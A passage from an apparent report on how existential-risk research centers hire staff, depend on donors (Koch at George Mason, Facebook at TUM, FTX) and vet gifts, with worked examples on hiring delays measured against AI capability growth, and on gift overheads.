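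A well-organized institute could avoid some of this loss, because it knows when each contract ends and can advertise early. FHI held very few planning meetings, which probably made the loss worse. An independent institute can dismiss people more easily than a university can, within employment law, so it can offer longer contracts and still correct hiring mistakes.

### What would a year's delay cost?

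Delay is most harmful when the subject of the research is changing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Such measures were doubling about every four months according to several estimates from 2026, including those in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

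As an illustration, suppose a center waits $T$ months for a researcher while task length doubles every $d$ months. By the time the researcher starts, task length has grown by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}.$$

If the length of tasks that systems can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of $2^3 = 8$ during a 12-month delay. A study the center designed for systems able to do one-hour tasks would begin when the newest systems could do eight-hour tasks.

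The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole series of models since GPT-2, which would make the factor about 3.6. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong forum post, gives the faster recent pace in its title but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. The newest measurements are also less certain than the older ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks new systems, still uses the 1.1 set of tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes that set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems already succeed at so many of the tasks that the set can barely measure further progress.

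The university is also responsible for only part of the 12 months. If an independent institute would have needed four months to get the same person to work, the university added eight, enough time for task length to double twice, a factor of four. An eightfold increase in task length doesn't make the research eight times less useful, since a good method for testing one generation of systems may work on the next.

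The calculation applies best to tests of current AI systems. Advice on an upcoming parliamentary vote, or forecasts during an epidemic, can lose nearly all their value in a few months for a different reason: the decision has already been made.

Hiring delays matter less for much existential-risk research because it goes out of date slowly. David Thorstad's argument about the value of reducing extinction risk would have been just as good a year later, and the risk from volcanoes won't change much while CSER fills a post. Some work on AI is slow too. Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence* in 2009 and published it in 2014, so an extra three months to hire an assistant would hardly have mattered. Slow hiring can still hurt a project like this if the best candidate takes another job in the meantime.

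### What are the checks for?

One of Bostrom's first hires at FHI was Sandberg, a fellow Swede he knew from a transhumanist mailing list. When Sandberg started work in 2006, he moved into the house where Bostrom lived and collected the rent. Members of the Faculty of Philosophy had interviewed Sandberg and asked him to explain his neuroscience, so if anyone complained that Bostrom had given a job to a friend, Oxford could point to more than Bostrom's word. Sandberg stayed for 18 years and was plainly a good choice. But a director who hires friends without a panel will sometimes choose badly, and others will have no way of knowing until much later.

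Open competition matters more in a small field where everyone knows everyone than it does in most fields. Advertising a post also reaches people the director has never met. FHI complained that Oxford's insistence on conventional academic careers kept out some people from under-represented groups. That is an objection to Oxford's hiring criteria, not to open competition, and hiring through friends could easily have excluded more of them.

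Ethics review protects people who take part in research, and it can stop a biologist from publishing something dangerous. Financial checks protect the funder from fraud and the department from making commitments it can't fund. Refusing to hire before a contract is signed seems more reasonable after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company, FTX. A university that hired researchers in the summer of 2022 because he had promised funding might have needed to find their salaries elsewhere by the winter.

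These are good reasons to have checks, but they don't justify every delay. The UK government's review defended research bureaucracy as a source of accountability and fairness, but found that universities were too cautious and did not always adapt their approvals to the level of risk. It praised the University of Southampton's online ethics review system, which sorts projects by risk and assigns more reviewers to the riskier ones. The system has greatly reduced waiting times, especially for low-risk projects, and saves staff time worth more than £150,000 a year.

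University College London seems to have made hiring both faster and fairer. In *Recruitment isn't an endurance test*, its head of recruitment, Goff (2026), says that applying for many jobs there used to take over an hour and now takes about four minutes. She reports that time-to-hire fell by 44 percent, applications rose by 450 percent, and the university hired more disabled people and more staff from diverse ethnic backgrounds. She is describing her own department's success and doesn't give the original time-to-hire in days. But if her figures are even roughly right, much of the old process did not make hiring fairer.

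### Does faster funding help?

Funders can make decisions more quickly. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research piloted a scheme, FAST, in which applicants answered three questions and got a decision in about six to eight weeks. It offered between £15,000 and £50,000, with 90 percent of the costs paid upfront and only light checks. The pilot funded the testing of inventions, so it is weak evidence of whether funders deciding quickly would pick good research on existential risk. The UK government's review also reports a concern that simpler applications could lead funders to favor "safe pairs of hands", since reviewers with less to read may rely more on reputation, which would disadvantage newcomers with strange ideas.

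FAST projects had to start within three weeks of the award. A university that takes 43 days to hire someone can meet that deadline only with people it already employs, so quick funding is of little use to a center that needs new staff.

The same institute tried to speed up its larger projects by sending successful applicants a letter of intent, so that they could begin preparing before the contract was final. Very few institutions could treat the letter as a firm enough commitment to start work.

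Some universities now have "trusted funder" policies, which let a center open an account and begin recruiting as soon as a reliable funder announces an award. The review recommended that all universities adopt one. Such a policy might have saved FHI some time on its Open Philanthropy grants, but it would not have overridden a hiring freeze, and a new donor would still have to earn the university's trust.

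A center can prepare for emergencies by keeping some staff on funding that isn't tied to a project. FHI already employed a biosecurity team when news of the coronavirus outbreak came in early 2020. The team warned colleagues to prepare to work from home before Britain's first lockdown, without anyone first having to approve a grant or advertise a job.

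## Do donors shape what privately funded centers study and say?

Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI were unrestricted, but the foundation chose to fund FHI rather than another group. A donor can influence a field through such choices without telling researchers what to write.

Donors can influence privately funded centers in four ways. A contract may give the donor formal powers, such as seats on a hiring committee. Donors also help determine which centers exist by choosing whom to fund. A director may pick staff and topics with the donor's tastes in mind. Researchers who need the next grant may keep quiet about something the donor would dislike.

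Each of these routes of donor influence leaves different evidence. Anyone who can obtain a contract can check its terms. Judging a donor's choice of centers requires comparing the winners with the proposals the donor rejected, which outsiders rarely see. If donors steer staff and topics, a center's work should change after the money arrives. Self-censorship is the hardest to detect because it produces no publications. The best evidence of it would be abandoned drafts, confidential surveys, or a change in what people write once they have a permanent job.

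### The Koch agreements at George Mason

George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, has received more money from the Charles Koch Foundation than any other American university. Charles Koch is an industrialist who promotes libertarian economics. According to Higher Ed Dive, the university made several agreements between 2003 and 2011 for donors to fund economics professors, and some of these agreements gave the donors a role in hiring.

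*Documents show ties between Kochs and university*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News, describes the terms for professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank on the campus. A five-member committee chose each professor, and the donors could name two of its members. The foundation had similar rights on advisory boards, which could recommend firing a professor who didn't meet the agreed standards.

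The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, wrote in 2014 that academic freedom was "never for sale". After a former student obtained the agreements in 2018, he conceded they fell short of the academic independence he expected. He also said they "did not give donors control over academic decisions", apparently because the donors had only a minority of the seats.

Two seats out of five can still matter a great deal. Suppose the committee decides by majority, and each of the other three members is equally likely to support or oppose a candidate. If the donor's two members both support the candidate, only one of the other three has to agree, and the chance of that is

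$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 87.5\%.$$

A donor can have a large influence on a committee without controlling a majority of its votes. If both of the donor's members oppose a candidate, all three of the others have to be in favor, and the candidate's chance of approval falls to 12.5 percent. Members of real committees talk to each other and often agree, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

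John Hardin, the foundation's director of university relations, denied in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants* (2018) that donors had a say in hiring or firing. He noted that the professors had won teaching awards and international recognition. He also said the foundation had dropped the disputed clauses from newer agreements after similar criticism of a 2008 grant to Florida State University, and he accused some activists of trying to silence ideas they disliked. His denial is hard to reconcile with the committee seats unless "a say" means the final decision. The awards don't rule out undue influence, since a donor who had it could still choose good professors.

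A George Mason University committee then reviewed 314 agreements and found 44 potential violations in 29 of them, or about 9 percent. Bethany Letiecq, a George Mason professor who led the campus chapter of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), reports these figures in the AAUP's *George Mason University’s Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*. The committee said it "did not find any egregious practices".

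Student campaigners disagreed. Deriso (2018) wrote in *Transparency Trainwreck* that the committee's own report described donors who could specify research outcomes, or withdraw their money if the university didn't hire or keep a particular person. She also complained that the committee had left out the agreements that prompted the review, those with affiliated bodies such as the Mercatus Center. Letiecq and Deriso were both campaigning against the agreements, but the committee's count alone shows that the problem went beyond a few old contracts.

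A gift can also change a university even if the donor has no role in choosing people. In 2016 the Koch Foundation and an anonymous donor gave George Mason's law school $30 million. In return, the university agreed to rename the school after the conservative judge Antonin Scalia and to fund twelve new faculty posts there for at least ten years. Letiecq points out that funding these posts could leave less money for other subjects. The university also had to tell the donor immediately if the dean changed.

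Emails from the time show that Leonard Leo, the anonymous donor's representative, asked about applicants to the law school and replied "Great!" when the dean told him of a new hire. The emails show how closely a donor's representative could follow a school's appointments, but Leo's reply isn't evidence that he influenced the decision, because the faculty had already voted unanimously for that person.

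George Mason University tightened its rules on donor agreements in 2019. The changes make future agreements easier for the public to review, though the university could still keep existing ones private, according to CBS News' *George Mason Tightens Donor Rules After Uproar Over Koch*. Under university policy, an advisory committee reviews gifts that raise concerns about academic freedom, and the president decides whether the university may accept them. The Charles Koch Foundation now publishes its multi-year agreements with universities, including the *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018), a seven-year contract for the economics department.

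Even with better contracts, donors can influence which kind of economics grows. Letiecq puts donations to George Mason from Koch and his foundation between 2005 and 2015 at nearly $100 million, and says libertarian-leaning economists now dominate the economics department. Koch's money may have changed the department, or he may have chosen it because its members already agreed with him. Either way, George Mason has more libertarian economics than it would have had without him.

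### Facebook's money in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) named the business ethicist Christoph Lütge as director. It called the institute independent, but also said that Facebook looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals". Facebook's comments would not be a veto, but a researcher hoping for more of its money might still take them very seriously.

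Lütge defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He said that written terms left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research, that its advisory board would include no Facebook employees, and that it was looking for other funders.

Virginia Dignum, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies try to avoid regulation by claiming to act ethically. She added that she didn't know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Her worry applies even if no one changes a finding, because a company can improve its reputation by paying for honest research. Lütge accepted that Facebook might benefit this way and saw nothing wrong with it if the research made algorithms fairer and safer. He also said Facebook could not simply hand over the money and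 ignore the results.

In a July 2019 answer published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, the Bavarian science ministry wrote that Facebook could not influence the content of the research. The ministry had not seen the contract and relied on TUM's statement that the company had set no conditions.

That December the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported on the agreement, and two documents appeared to have leaked. One was a gift letter and the other a "Research and Development Agreement", although TUM had announced the money as a gift. Verena Osgyan (2019), a Green member of the parliament, then asked the government in *Kooperation zwischen der Technischen Universität München und Facebook* whether the arrangement was compatible with academic freedom. A research agreement doesn't necessarily give a company control over research, but the ministry couldn't rule that out without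 reading the contract, and it had already told parliament that there was no such control.

### Does sponsorship change results?

Contracts can show what a donor was able to do, but they rarely show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Medicine has better evidence of such influence, because many researchers study similar treatments and only some of them take money from the manufacturer.

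Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled such comparisons for drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies reported that a treatment worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

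The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks for bias, so careless or dishonest methods don't seem to explain the gap. A company can get a good result honestly by testing its drug against a weak competitor or studying the patients most likely to benefit, and a reviewer checking the paper for mistakes would find none.

These numbers don't apply directly to existential risk. A drug company makes money when a trial favors its drug, whereas a philanthropist earns nothing if researchers conclude that pandemics are especially dangerous. Much of the research also consists of arguments and concepts, which nobody can sort into favorable and unfavorable results as they can drug trials. Donors who own shares in AI companies are more like drug companies, since research that leads to stricter rules could cost them money or hurt their companies' competitors.

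Philanthropists may still like to hear that they have chosen an important cause. If funding influences research mainly through the choice of question, as it seems to in medicine, peer review won't protect existential-risk research from that influence either. Medical researchers could measure the effect only because they had plenty of independently funded studies for comparison, and existential-risk research has far fewer.

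### A small number of donors

Open Philanthropy's 2017 and 2018 grants made up roughly two-thirds of the income that Sandberg itemizes for FHI over the institute's life. The foundation was also GPI's main funder.

Concentration matters even if the main funder is fair-minded. Suppose that a funder has a chance $p$ of supporting a good proposal that challenges its own views. With $n$ funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

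$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each funder has a 30 percent chance of approving a proposal and decides independently, a researcher with five possible funders has an 83 percent chance of getting funded, compared with 30 percent for a researcher with only one. This advantage can disappear if the five funders all ask the same advisers, because they will tend to reject the same proposals.

Existential-risk funders often know each other well. Jaan Tallinn co-founded CSER and was one of its early donors. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later paid for CSER's director, so two of the center's sources of support were linked through him. Tallinn has also invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He could therefore gain or lose money from policies that CSER's researchers recommend.

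Jaan Tallinn's investments don't show that he has influenced CSER's research, and he worried about AI risk before most investors had heard of it. A better test would be whether CSER's staff avoid criticizing companies he has invested in, or treat those companies more gently than their competitors.

CSER's choice of subjects gives little sign that its donors have narrowed its work to AI. The center has published papers on climate change and volcanoes. It also advised governments in 2022 on pandemics and the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Future of Life Institute, a donor best known for its work on AI. But CSER did most of this work before the institute's 2023 grant, so the subjects it studied afterwards would be a better test.

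### Did the money come before the topic?

FHI probably would not have existed without a donor who already shared its outlook. The donor, James Martin, thought the twenty-first century would "make or break" humanity. Sandberg writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated", since he also took a special interest in FHI's work and promoted it on his visits to Oxford. A different donor might have funded an Oxford institute on some other neglected subject.

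After FHI was founded, some of its funding changed what it studied. For example, it did insurance research for Amlin and other work to win academic grants. Sandberg quotes an early comment by someone at FHI who worried that private donors would hold this less relevant work against the institute. Private money can therefore free researchers from one funder's priorities while making them more dependent on another's.

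FHI turned to AI before Elon Musk became a donor. It held its first AI-focused conference in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Musk publicly praised it and then donated. Ough calls his donation the first major funding for work on AI safety. FHI researchers also received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, which Musk largely paid for.

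So Musk can't have caused FHI's interest in AI, though his money and Open Philanthropy's probably helped its AI research grow faster than its work on other subjects. Sandberg says that Open Philanthropy was "aligned with FHI's mission". A funder like that has little need to give instructions, because it has picked people who already want to do the work it values.

Musk's support later caused problems for FHI that had little to do with research. Ough writes that Musk's enthusiasm for the center became a "reputational hazard". A donor can make outsiders suspicious of a center's conclusions even if he has never tried to influence them. The center can't easily prove its independence, because researchers who freely agree with a donor will publish much the same things as researchers who are trying to please him.

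### Who would criticize a funder?

The best evidence against widespread self-censorship is that Open Philanthropy kept funding GPI after David Thorstad attacked the case for reducing existential risk. This shows that the funder could tolerate serious criticism, but it doesn't show how many other people decided against writing something similar. Thorstad could also look for his next job in an ordinary philosophy department, which may have made criticism less risky for him.

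A researcher who wants to stay in existential-risk work has more to lose. If one foundation supports most of the possible employers, offending it could hurt the researcher's applications to several of them. The foundation may be willing to fund critics, but a researcher on a two-year contract can't be sure of that and may decide it is safer to write about something else.

Centers can also become politically dependent on a donor. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to lobby Oxford's vice-chancellor on its behalf. Staff who had just asked a foundation for help would find it awkward to publish an attack on its priorities.

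### Does a university protect researchers from donors?

A permanent professor whose salary comes from the university can displease a donor without losing their job. Hilary Greaves had this kind of security at GPI, but the institute's early-career fellows did not. Teaching income also helps, because student fees don't depend on a donor's opinion of a center's papers.

Lütge argued that temporary posts could make an institute more independent. A university that uses a five-year grant to create permanent professorships will need more money when the grant ends, and he thought this would give it a reason to avoid antagonizing Facebook. If it hires only doctoral students and postdocs, it can let the contracts expire. This is a reasonable argument about the university's interests, but it leaves out the postdocs, who will still need jobs when the money runs out. A renewed grant from Facebook would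 be one of the most obvious ways for them to stay employed.

The people who run a university may also depend on donors. Letiecq reports an estimate that Cabrera received 75 percent of his salary from the George Mason University Foundation, the separate nonprofit that manages the university's gifts. She doesn't show that this affected his decisions. Still, a president who has to raise money is not an ideal judge of whether a large gift is too restrictive, and a center's staff may have little influence over the president's decision.

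A university has many people who can object to a donor's influence. At George Mason, the faculty senate, the AAUP chapter and a student group all demanded to see the Koch agreements, and most of their members didn't depend on Koch for their jobs. Because the university was a public body, they could use Virginia's freedom-of-information law, though a judge ruled that the law did not cover the university's foundation. Oxford and Cambridge are subject to Britain's equivalent law, which generally doesn't apply to independent nonprofits.

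This kind of protection works slowly. George Mason's faculty senate set up a task force on donor agreements in February 2011, and the critical documents came out in April 2018. A researcher's three-year contract that began with the task force would have ended four years before the documents came out.

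## How do universities vet and restrict gifts from technology and cryptocurrency fortunes?

A university has the most power over donors before it accepts their money, because it can still refuse it. Oxford, Cambridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) all have committees that review large or sensitive gifts. Their checks work best on people with long public records. Someone who made a fortune in cryptocurrency three years ago has hardly any record, and any problems may come out only after the university has spent the gift.

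### What went wrong at LSE, MIT and Harvard

In 2009 the London School of Economics (LSE) accepted a pledge of £1.5 million from a foundation run by Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's ruler, who had just taken a doctorate there. LSE had received £300,000 when the Libyan uprising began in 2011, and its director, Howard Davies, resigned. Harry Woolf, a former Lord Chief Justice, led an inquiry that criticized the school's checks on the source of the foundation's money. The scandal is a good example of what gift rules are for, though Cambridge had already published ethical guidelines for gifts in 2001 and Oxford had set up its committee in 2009.

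MIT had no rules for controversial donors when it took money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to sex offenses involving a minor. He gave MIT $850,000 between 2002 and 2017, according to Times Higher Education's *Epstein’s Bard donations spotlight perils of college fundraising*. MIT's inquiry found that accepting his money after the conviction was the result of "collective and significant errors in judgment." Senior administrators knew about the conviction and let the gifts continue on the understanding that they would stay small and unpublicized.

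Harvard received about $9 million from Epstein, all before his conviction, and then refused further gifts. But he still visited the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, a research center he had funded, more than 40 times after that. Vetting gifts would not have prevented these visits, because they involved no new gift. Harvard's 2020 policy stated that endowing a chair doesn't entitle a donor to choose the professor, and it required a committee to review large corporate gifts (*New Harvard gift policy and more*, Harvard Magazine, 2020).

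The US Department of Justice released many more Epstein files in 2025 and 2026, and they showed that he had also cultivated trustees and administrators. Some universities put professors under review, canceled conferences or closed research centers, according to The Guardian's *Epstein files cast pall among US faculty and students* (2026). A center can therefore be harmed by a relationship that ended years earlier.

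In WYSO's *Jeffrey Epstein's financial ties to higher education raises questions and protests* (2026), Jim Langley, a philanthropy consultant who raised money for universities for 30 years, said the affair exposed a vulnerability in fundraising that Epstein had been "very cunning" about exploiting. Epstein could also give alongside other donors, so a university that checked only the main donor would have missed him. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the retail billionaire Les Wexner, his wife and their charities had given Ohio State University well over $200 million. That total included their share of a $5 million gift for the university's football complex, which they split with a foundation Epstein ran.

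### Who decides?

The University of Cambridge publishes the most detail on how it vets gifts. Under its *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025), the head of a department or similar institution can accept up to £100,000 after a brief check. Only the Vice-Chancellor can accept more. A donor's gifts to the same department count together, so two gifts of £60,000 would need the Vice-Chancellor's approval. A committee considers every gift of £4 million or more, and any other likely to attract significant public interest.

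The Vice-Chancellor normally chairs Cambridge's benefactions committee, but an outside member chairs it when it advises the Vice-Chancellor on gifts, according to the university's *Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs*. The committee judges the risk to the university's reputation and leaves the dangers of the research to other bodies. A department head who would personally benefit from a gift must tell the fundraising office, which can limit that person's role in accepting it. This rule matters for research centers because the people who know a donor best are often those whose salaries the donor would pay.

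Cambridge's checklist includes tax evasion, bribery, court cases, sanctions and political connections. Under its guidelines, the committee should ignore "mere rumour" about unproven crimes, but take care if the gift could seriously damage the university's reputation.

Oxford has a committee that reviews donations referred to it by staff and either decides the cases itself or passes them to the university's Council. The University of Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009) requires the chair to be a college head or an external member of Council, and sets no amount above which the committee must review a gift. Christ Church, Oxford's *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* reproduces the university's guidelines as they stood in 2020. Under these guidelines, the university must refuse money if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that it would be acquiring the proceeds of crime.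 It will consider a donor with a tarnished reputation if the behavior that caused the damage has "clearly ceased". Once Oxford has approved a donor, it assumes it will approve the next gift unless circumstances have changed. This saves time with an old family foundation but is riskier with a company founder, whose circumstances can change within weeks.

MIT's gift committee advises the provost, who chairs it. Its other members are three senior administrators and two professors. *Future of gift acceptance*, a letter from MIT's then president, Rafael Reif, describes a six-month trial in 2021 with much lower thresholds for committee review. The committee reviewed about 150 gifts, and a group of senior staff reviewed nearly 600. If the committee had met monthly, as it usually does now, it would have had about 25 gifts to discuss at each meeting. Its members then agreed to raise the thresholds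 again, provided that the staff continued to review smaller gifts thoroughly.

MIT also gives its staff a list of questions, the *Guidelines for Outside Engagements* (2021). Some answers are "red lights", such as support for gross human rights violations. Others are "yellow lights", which call for more thought. One yellow-light question is whether the person considering the gift would be willing to disclose it publicly. The administrators who kept Epstein's gifts quiet would almost certainly have had to answer no.

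The universities differ most over donors they cannot identify. Cambridge refuses their gifts, though it will keep a donor's name out of the press. Oxford accepts money through intermediaries only if the committee's chair and the chief fundraiser both know who is behind it and approve. MIT tries for a year to identify the donor and, if it fails, puts the money into an unrestricted fund, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

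Outsiders can read the gift criteria at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, but not most of the decisions. Oxford's committee reports each year to the university's Council, and Cambridge's reports to its Audit Committee. MIT's provost reports to the faculty and the governing board, and the MIT Gift Policy Guide is open only to people with a university login. Cambridge warns donors that it may have to disclose a gift in response to a freedom-of-information request.

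### What is different about new fortunes?

Cambridge's checklist gives defense, gambling, palm oil and social media as examples of industries that could harm its reputation. Cryptocurrency is not on the list, but a department head might well consider it a risk too.

Cryptocurrency transfers are easy to trace because most blockchains record them publicly, but the records list addresses rather than people. Finding out who controls an address can take specialist software or a court order. If the donor founded a cryptocurrency exchange, the university also needs to know whether the exchange verified its customers' identities, even if the money came openly from trading fees.

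Ben Delo, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, gave £5 million in 2018 to Worcester College, Oxford, where he had studied. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged him and his co-founders with failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. A search for charges or convictions at the time of the gift would have found none.

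Under Oxford's guidelines, the university reconsiders a gift when new information emerges that might have made it unacceptable and that the university "could not reasonably have known" at the time. It's unclear whether Delo's case would meet this test. Prosecutors charged him over how BitMEX operated rather than over the money he gave away. BitMEX had let people trade with little more than an email address, which a fundraiser who checked could have discovered in 2018. Read literally, the test makes it harder to reconsider a gift if the original check was careless.

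Oxford's colleges are separate charities, so the university's test did not automatically apply to Delo's gift. The university's committee advises a college about a gift only if the college asks. Under University College, Oxford's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2024), the group that considers high-risk major donors consists of the development director, the finance bursar, the college accountant and one member of the fundraising committee. They may be careful, but all four have roles connected with the college's money.

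MIT treats a felony conviction, or an indictment from which the donor has not been cleared, as a red light, or a yellow one if there are mitigating circumstances. A founder whom prosecutors are investigating but have not charged would pass this check. The university may not know about the investigation, since prosecutors often keep them secret. This gap matters more for young industries, where regulators are still working out which rules apply.

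Universities screen large gifts more thoroughly than small ones, according to a February interview in Fortune (2026). This is a sensible use of staff time, but a donor can become familiar to a university through modest gifts before offering a large one.

A technology donor may also have a financial interest in the research. According to *Donations and research funding*, the University of Oxford objects to conflicts of interest "that cannot be disclosed and appropriately managed". This allows an investor in an AI company to pay for research on AI policy if the investment is disclosed and the university keeps control. At Cambridge, money does not count as a donation if the funder gets exclusive access to the results, rights to intellectual property or a say in academic appointments. Cambridge also expects the results of donated research to have no commercial value for the donor. That condition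 seems aimed at patents and products, so it probably wouldn't exclude research that could change how governments regulate the donor's company.

### A £5 million gift in tokens

Suppose the founder of a cryptocurrency company offers a university tokens worth £5 million for research on engineered pandemics. This hypothetical university follows Cambridge's approval rules and applies Oxford's charge on gifts, so the example uses published figures where they exist.

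The gift is over £4 million, so it goes to the committee. The fundraising office identifies the donor, asks for evidence of how the donor acquired the tokens, and checks sanctions lists and court records. Meanwhile, lawyers draft an agreement that restricts the money to pandemic research. It also has to cover what happens if only part of the money arrives, and it lets the university remove the donor's name from a program after a scandal. In this example, the whole process takes eight weeks.

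Cambridge generally sells non-cash gifts as soon as it receives them. This protects the university from later price changes, but the donor owns the cryptocurrency tokens during the eight weeks of checks, so price changes in that period can still affect the gift's value. If a broker charges 1 percent to convert the tokens into pounds, the university receives 99 percent of their sale value.

Oxford takes a one-time charge from every gift, currently 2.5 percent up to a maximum of £250,000, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Donor Charter* (2024). Assume that the department then takes another 20 percent as overhead for offices, administrators and equipment. If the tokens are worth $V$ when the donor offers them and lose a fraction $d$ of their value during the checks, research receives

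$$V(1-d)(1-0.01)(1-0.025)(1-0.20).$$

| | Price unchanged | Price falls 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value when the university sells | £5,000,000 | £4,000,000 |
| After the 1% conversion cost | £4,950,000 | £3,960,000 |
| After the 2.5% charge on gifts | £4,826,250 | £3,861,000 |
| After 20% overhead | £3,861,000 | £3,088,800 |

If the cryptocurrency's price holds, about 77 percent of the original £5 million gift reaches research. That would fund five researchers, at a cost of £80,000 each per year, for nearly ten years, ignoring pay rises. If the price falls by a fifth, the money would last less than eight years. A slightly bigger fall would take the gift below the £4 million threshold while the committee was still considering it, though a cryptocurrency gift of this size would probably attract enough public interest to stay on the agenda.

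The price could also rise during the checks, so the delay doesn't necessarily lose money. But the center can't safely promise anyone a job until it knows how much it will have. It could ask the donor to sell the tokens first and give cash. If the donor is a British taxpayer, the university could then claim Gift Aid, a tax relief on charitable donations that applies only to gifts of money. On £5 million, it could claim an extra £1.25 million from the government, provided the donor had paid at least that much income or capital gains tax that year. But the donor might owe tax on the sale.

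Donors often dislike paying overhead, and Cambridge advises its staff to explain why the costs are unavoidable. Harvard's 2020 policy doesn't let donors forbid overhead charges. If a donor insisted that all the money go to researchers, the university would still have to heat their offices and pay for it from another budget.

If the university's academic priorities change before it has spent the money, Oxford's policy is to discuss other uses with the donor.

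### Returning the money

Universities rarely return large gifts. Vanderbilt University did so in 2016 to remove the word "Confederate" from a dormitory, paying back $1.2 million for a donation that a Confederate heritage group had made 83 years earlier, according to WGBH (2019). Instead of returning Epstein's $850,000, MIT gave the same amount to four nonprofits that support survivors of sexual abuse.

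Under MIT's *General Gift Acceptance Principles*, a donor gives up the money irrevocably. Cambridge's committee can return a gift or change its purpose only "where there are legal grounds for doing so". This restriction protects students and researchers as well as the university's budget, because a charity holds its money for particular purposes and can't return it just to end bad publicity.

A donor's bankruptcy can force a university or nonprofit to return a gift. Before Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, he and his colleagues had given large sums to universities and to nonprofits working on existential risk. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can generally recover gifts it made in the two years before the bankruptcy if it was insolvent or defrauding its creditors at the time. State laws sometimes let them go back further.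 The recipient may have to pay even if it knew nothing of the fraud, because it gave the company nothing of comparable value in return.

Stanford University said in 2023 that it would return all the money it had received from FTX and related entities, about $5.5 million. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, returned a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity through which some of the Global Priorities Institute's funding had passed, agreed to pay the bankrupt company $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022.

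University checks might not have kept out FTX's money. Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried had no convictions, well-known investors had backed him, and politicians had met him willingly. But Cambridge's rules on instalments would have limited the damage. Under these rules, if a donor promises to fund a three-year job in stages, the department should wait until it has all the money, offer one-year contracts, or agree to cover any missing payments itself. A center that followed them could still have had to return money, but it would not have relied on payments that never arrived.

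An independent institute can accept a gift much faster. Its board could check the founder of a cryptocurrency company in a week, sell the tokens the same day and start hiring. In the example above, it would avoid Oxford's 2.5 percent charge and seven weeks of price changes, though it would have to pay for its own rent and accountants. But a small board is less likely to include anyone who knows how to investigate a fortune, and if its members like the donor, there is no outside committee to object.

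Suppose an institute spends £1 million a year and receives £2 million from a founder. His company goes bankrupt after the institute has spent £1.5 million of the gift. If the administrators demand the full amount, the institute has to find another £1.5 million, or 18 months' spending. Even if they settle for half, the institute will use up its remaining £500,000, still owe another £500,000, and have nothing for salaries. A large university could pay the whole sum and carry on, although the department that received the gift might have to bear the loss.

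The institute could protect itself by leaving the founder's money unspent for two years, until most claims under the federal rule would be too late, but this would make it slower than the university.

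## Should existential-risk research appear in journals or in reports and forum posts?

Before a journal publishes a paper, experts review it, and the editor can reject it if they find problems. Much of the writing on existential risk is never peer reviewed. Institutes publish it as reports, or researchers post it on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, and readers find any mistakes only after publication, if at all.

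### Five ways to publish

A journal editor may reject a paper without consulting anyone else, which academics call desk rejection. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, recalls doubting the practice because editors had unfairly desk-rejected some of his own papers. Now an editor himself, he thinks it's necessary because submissions keep rising, and some are written by language models or by people with little interest in science.

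If the editor doesn't reject the paper outright, it usually goes to at least two anonymous specialists, who recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. In many fields the reviewers don't see the author's name either, which limits the advantage of working at a famous university. The author revises the paper and the reviewers read it again, sometimes more than once.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review thousands of papers at once by a fixed date. A preprint is a paper that its author puts online before review, or instead of it. An institute report gets whatever checking the institute arranges. Anyone can post on a forum, where readers check posts by commenting on them.

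| Route | Who checks it first | Usual wait | Main readers | Value for a career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | An editor and specialists | Six months to years | Academics in one discipline | High in most academic fields |
| Conference | Several reviewers | About four months | AI researchers | High in machine learning |
| Preprint | Almost nobody | Days | Much the same specialists | Shows who had an idea first |
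| Institute report | Whoever the institute asks | Up to the institute | Officials and funders | Useful in policy work |
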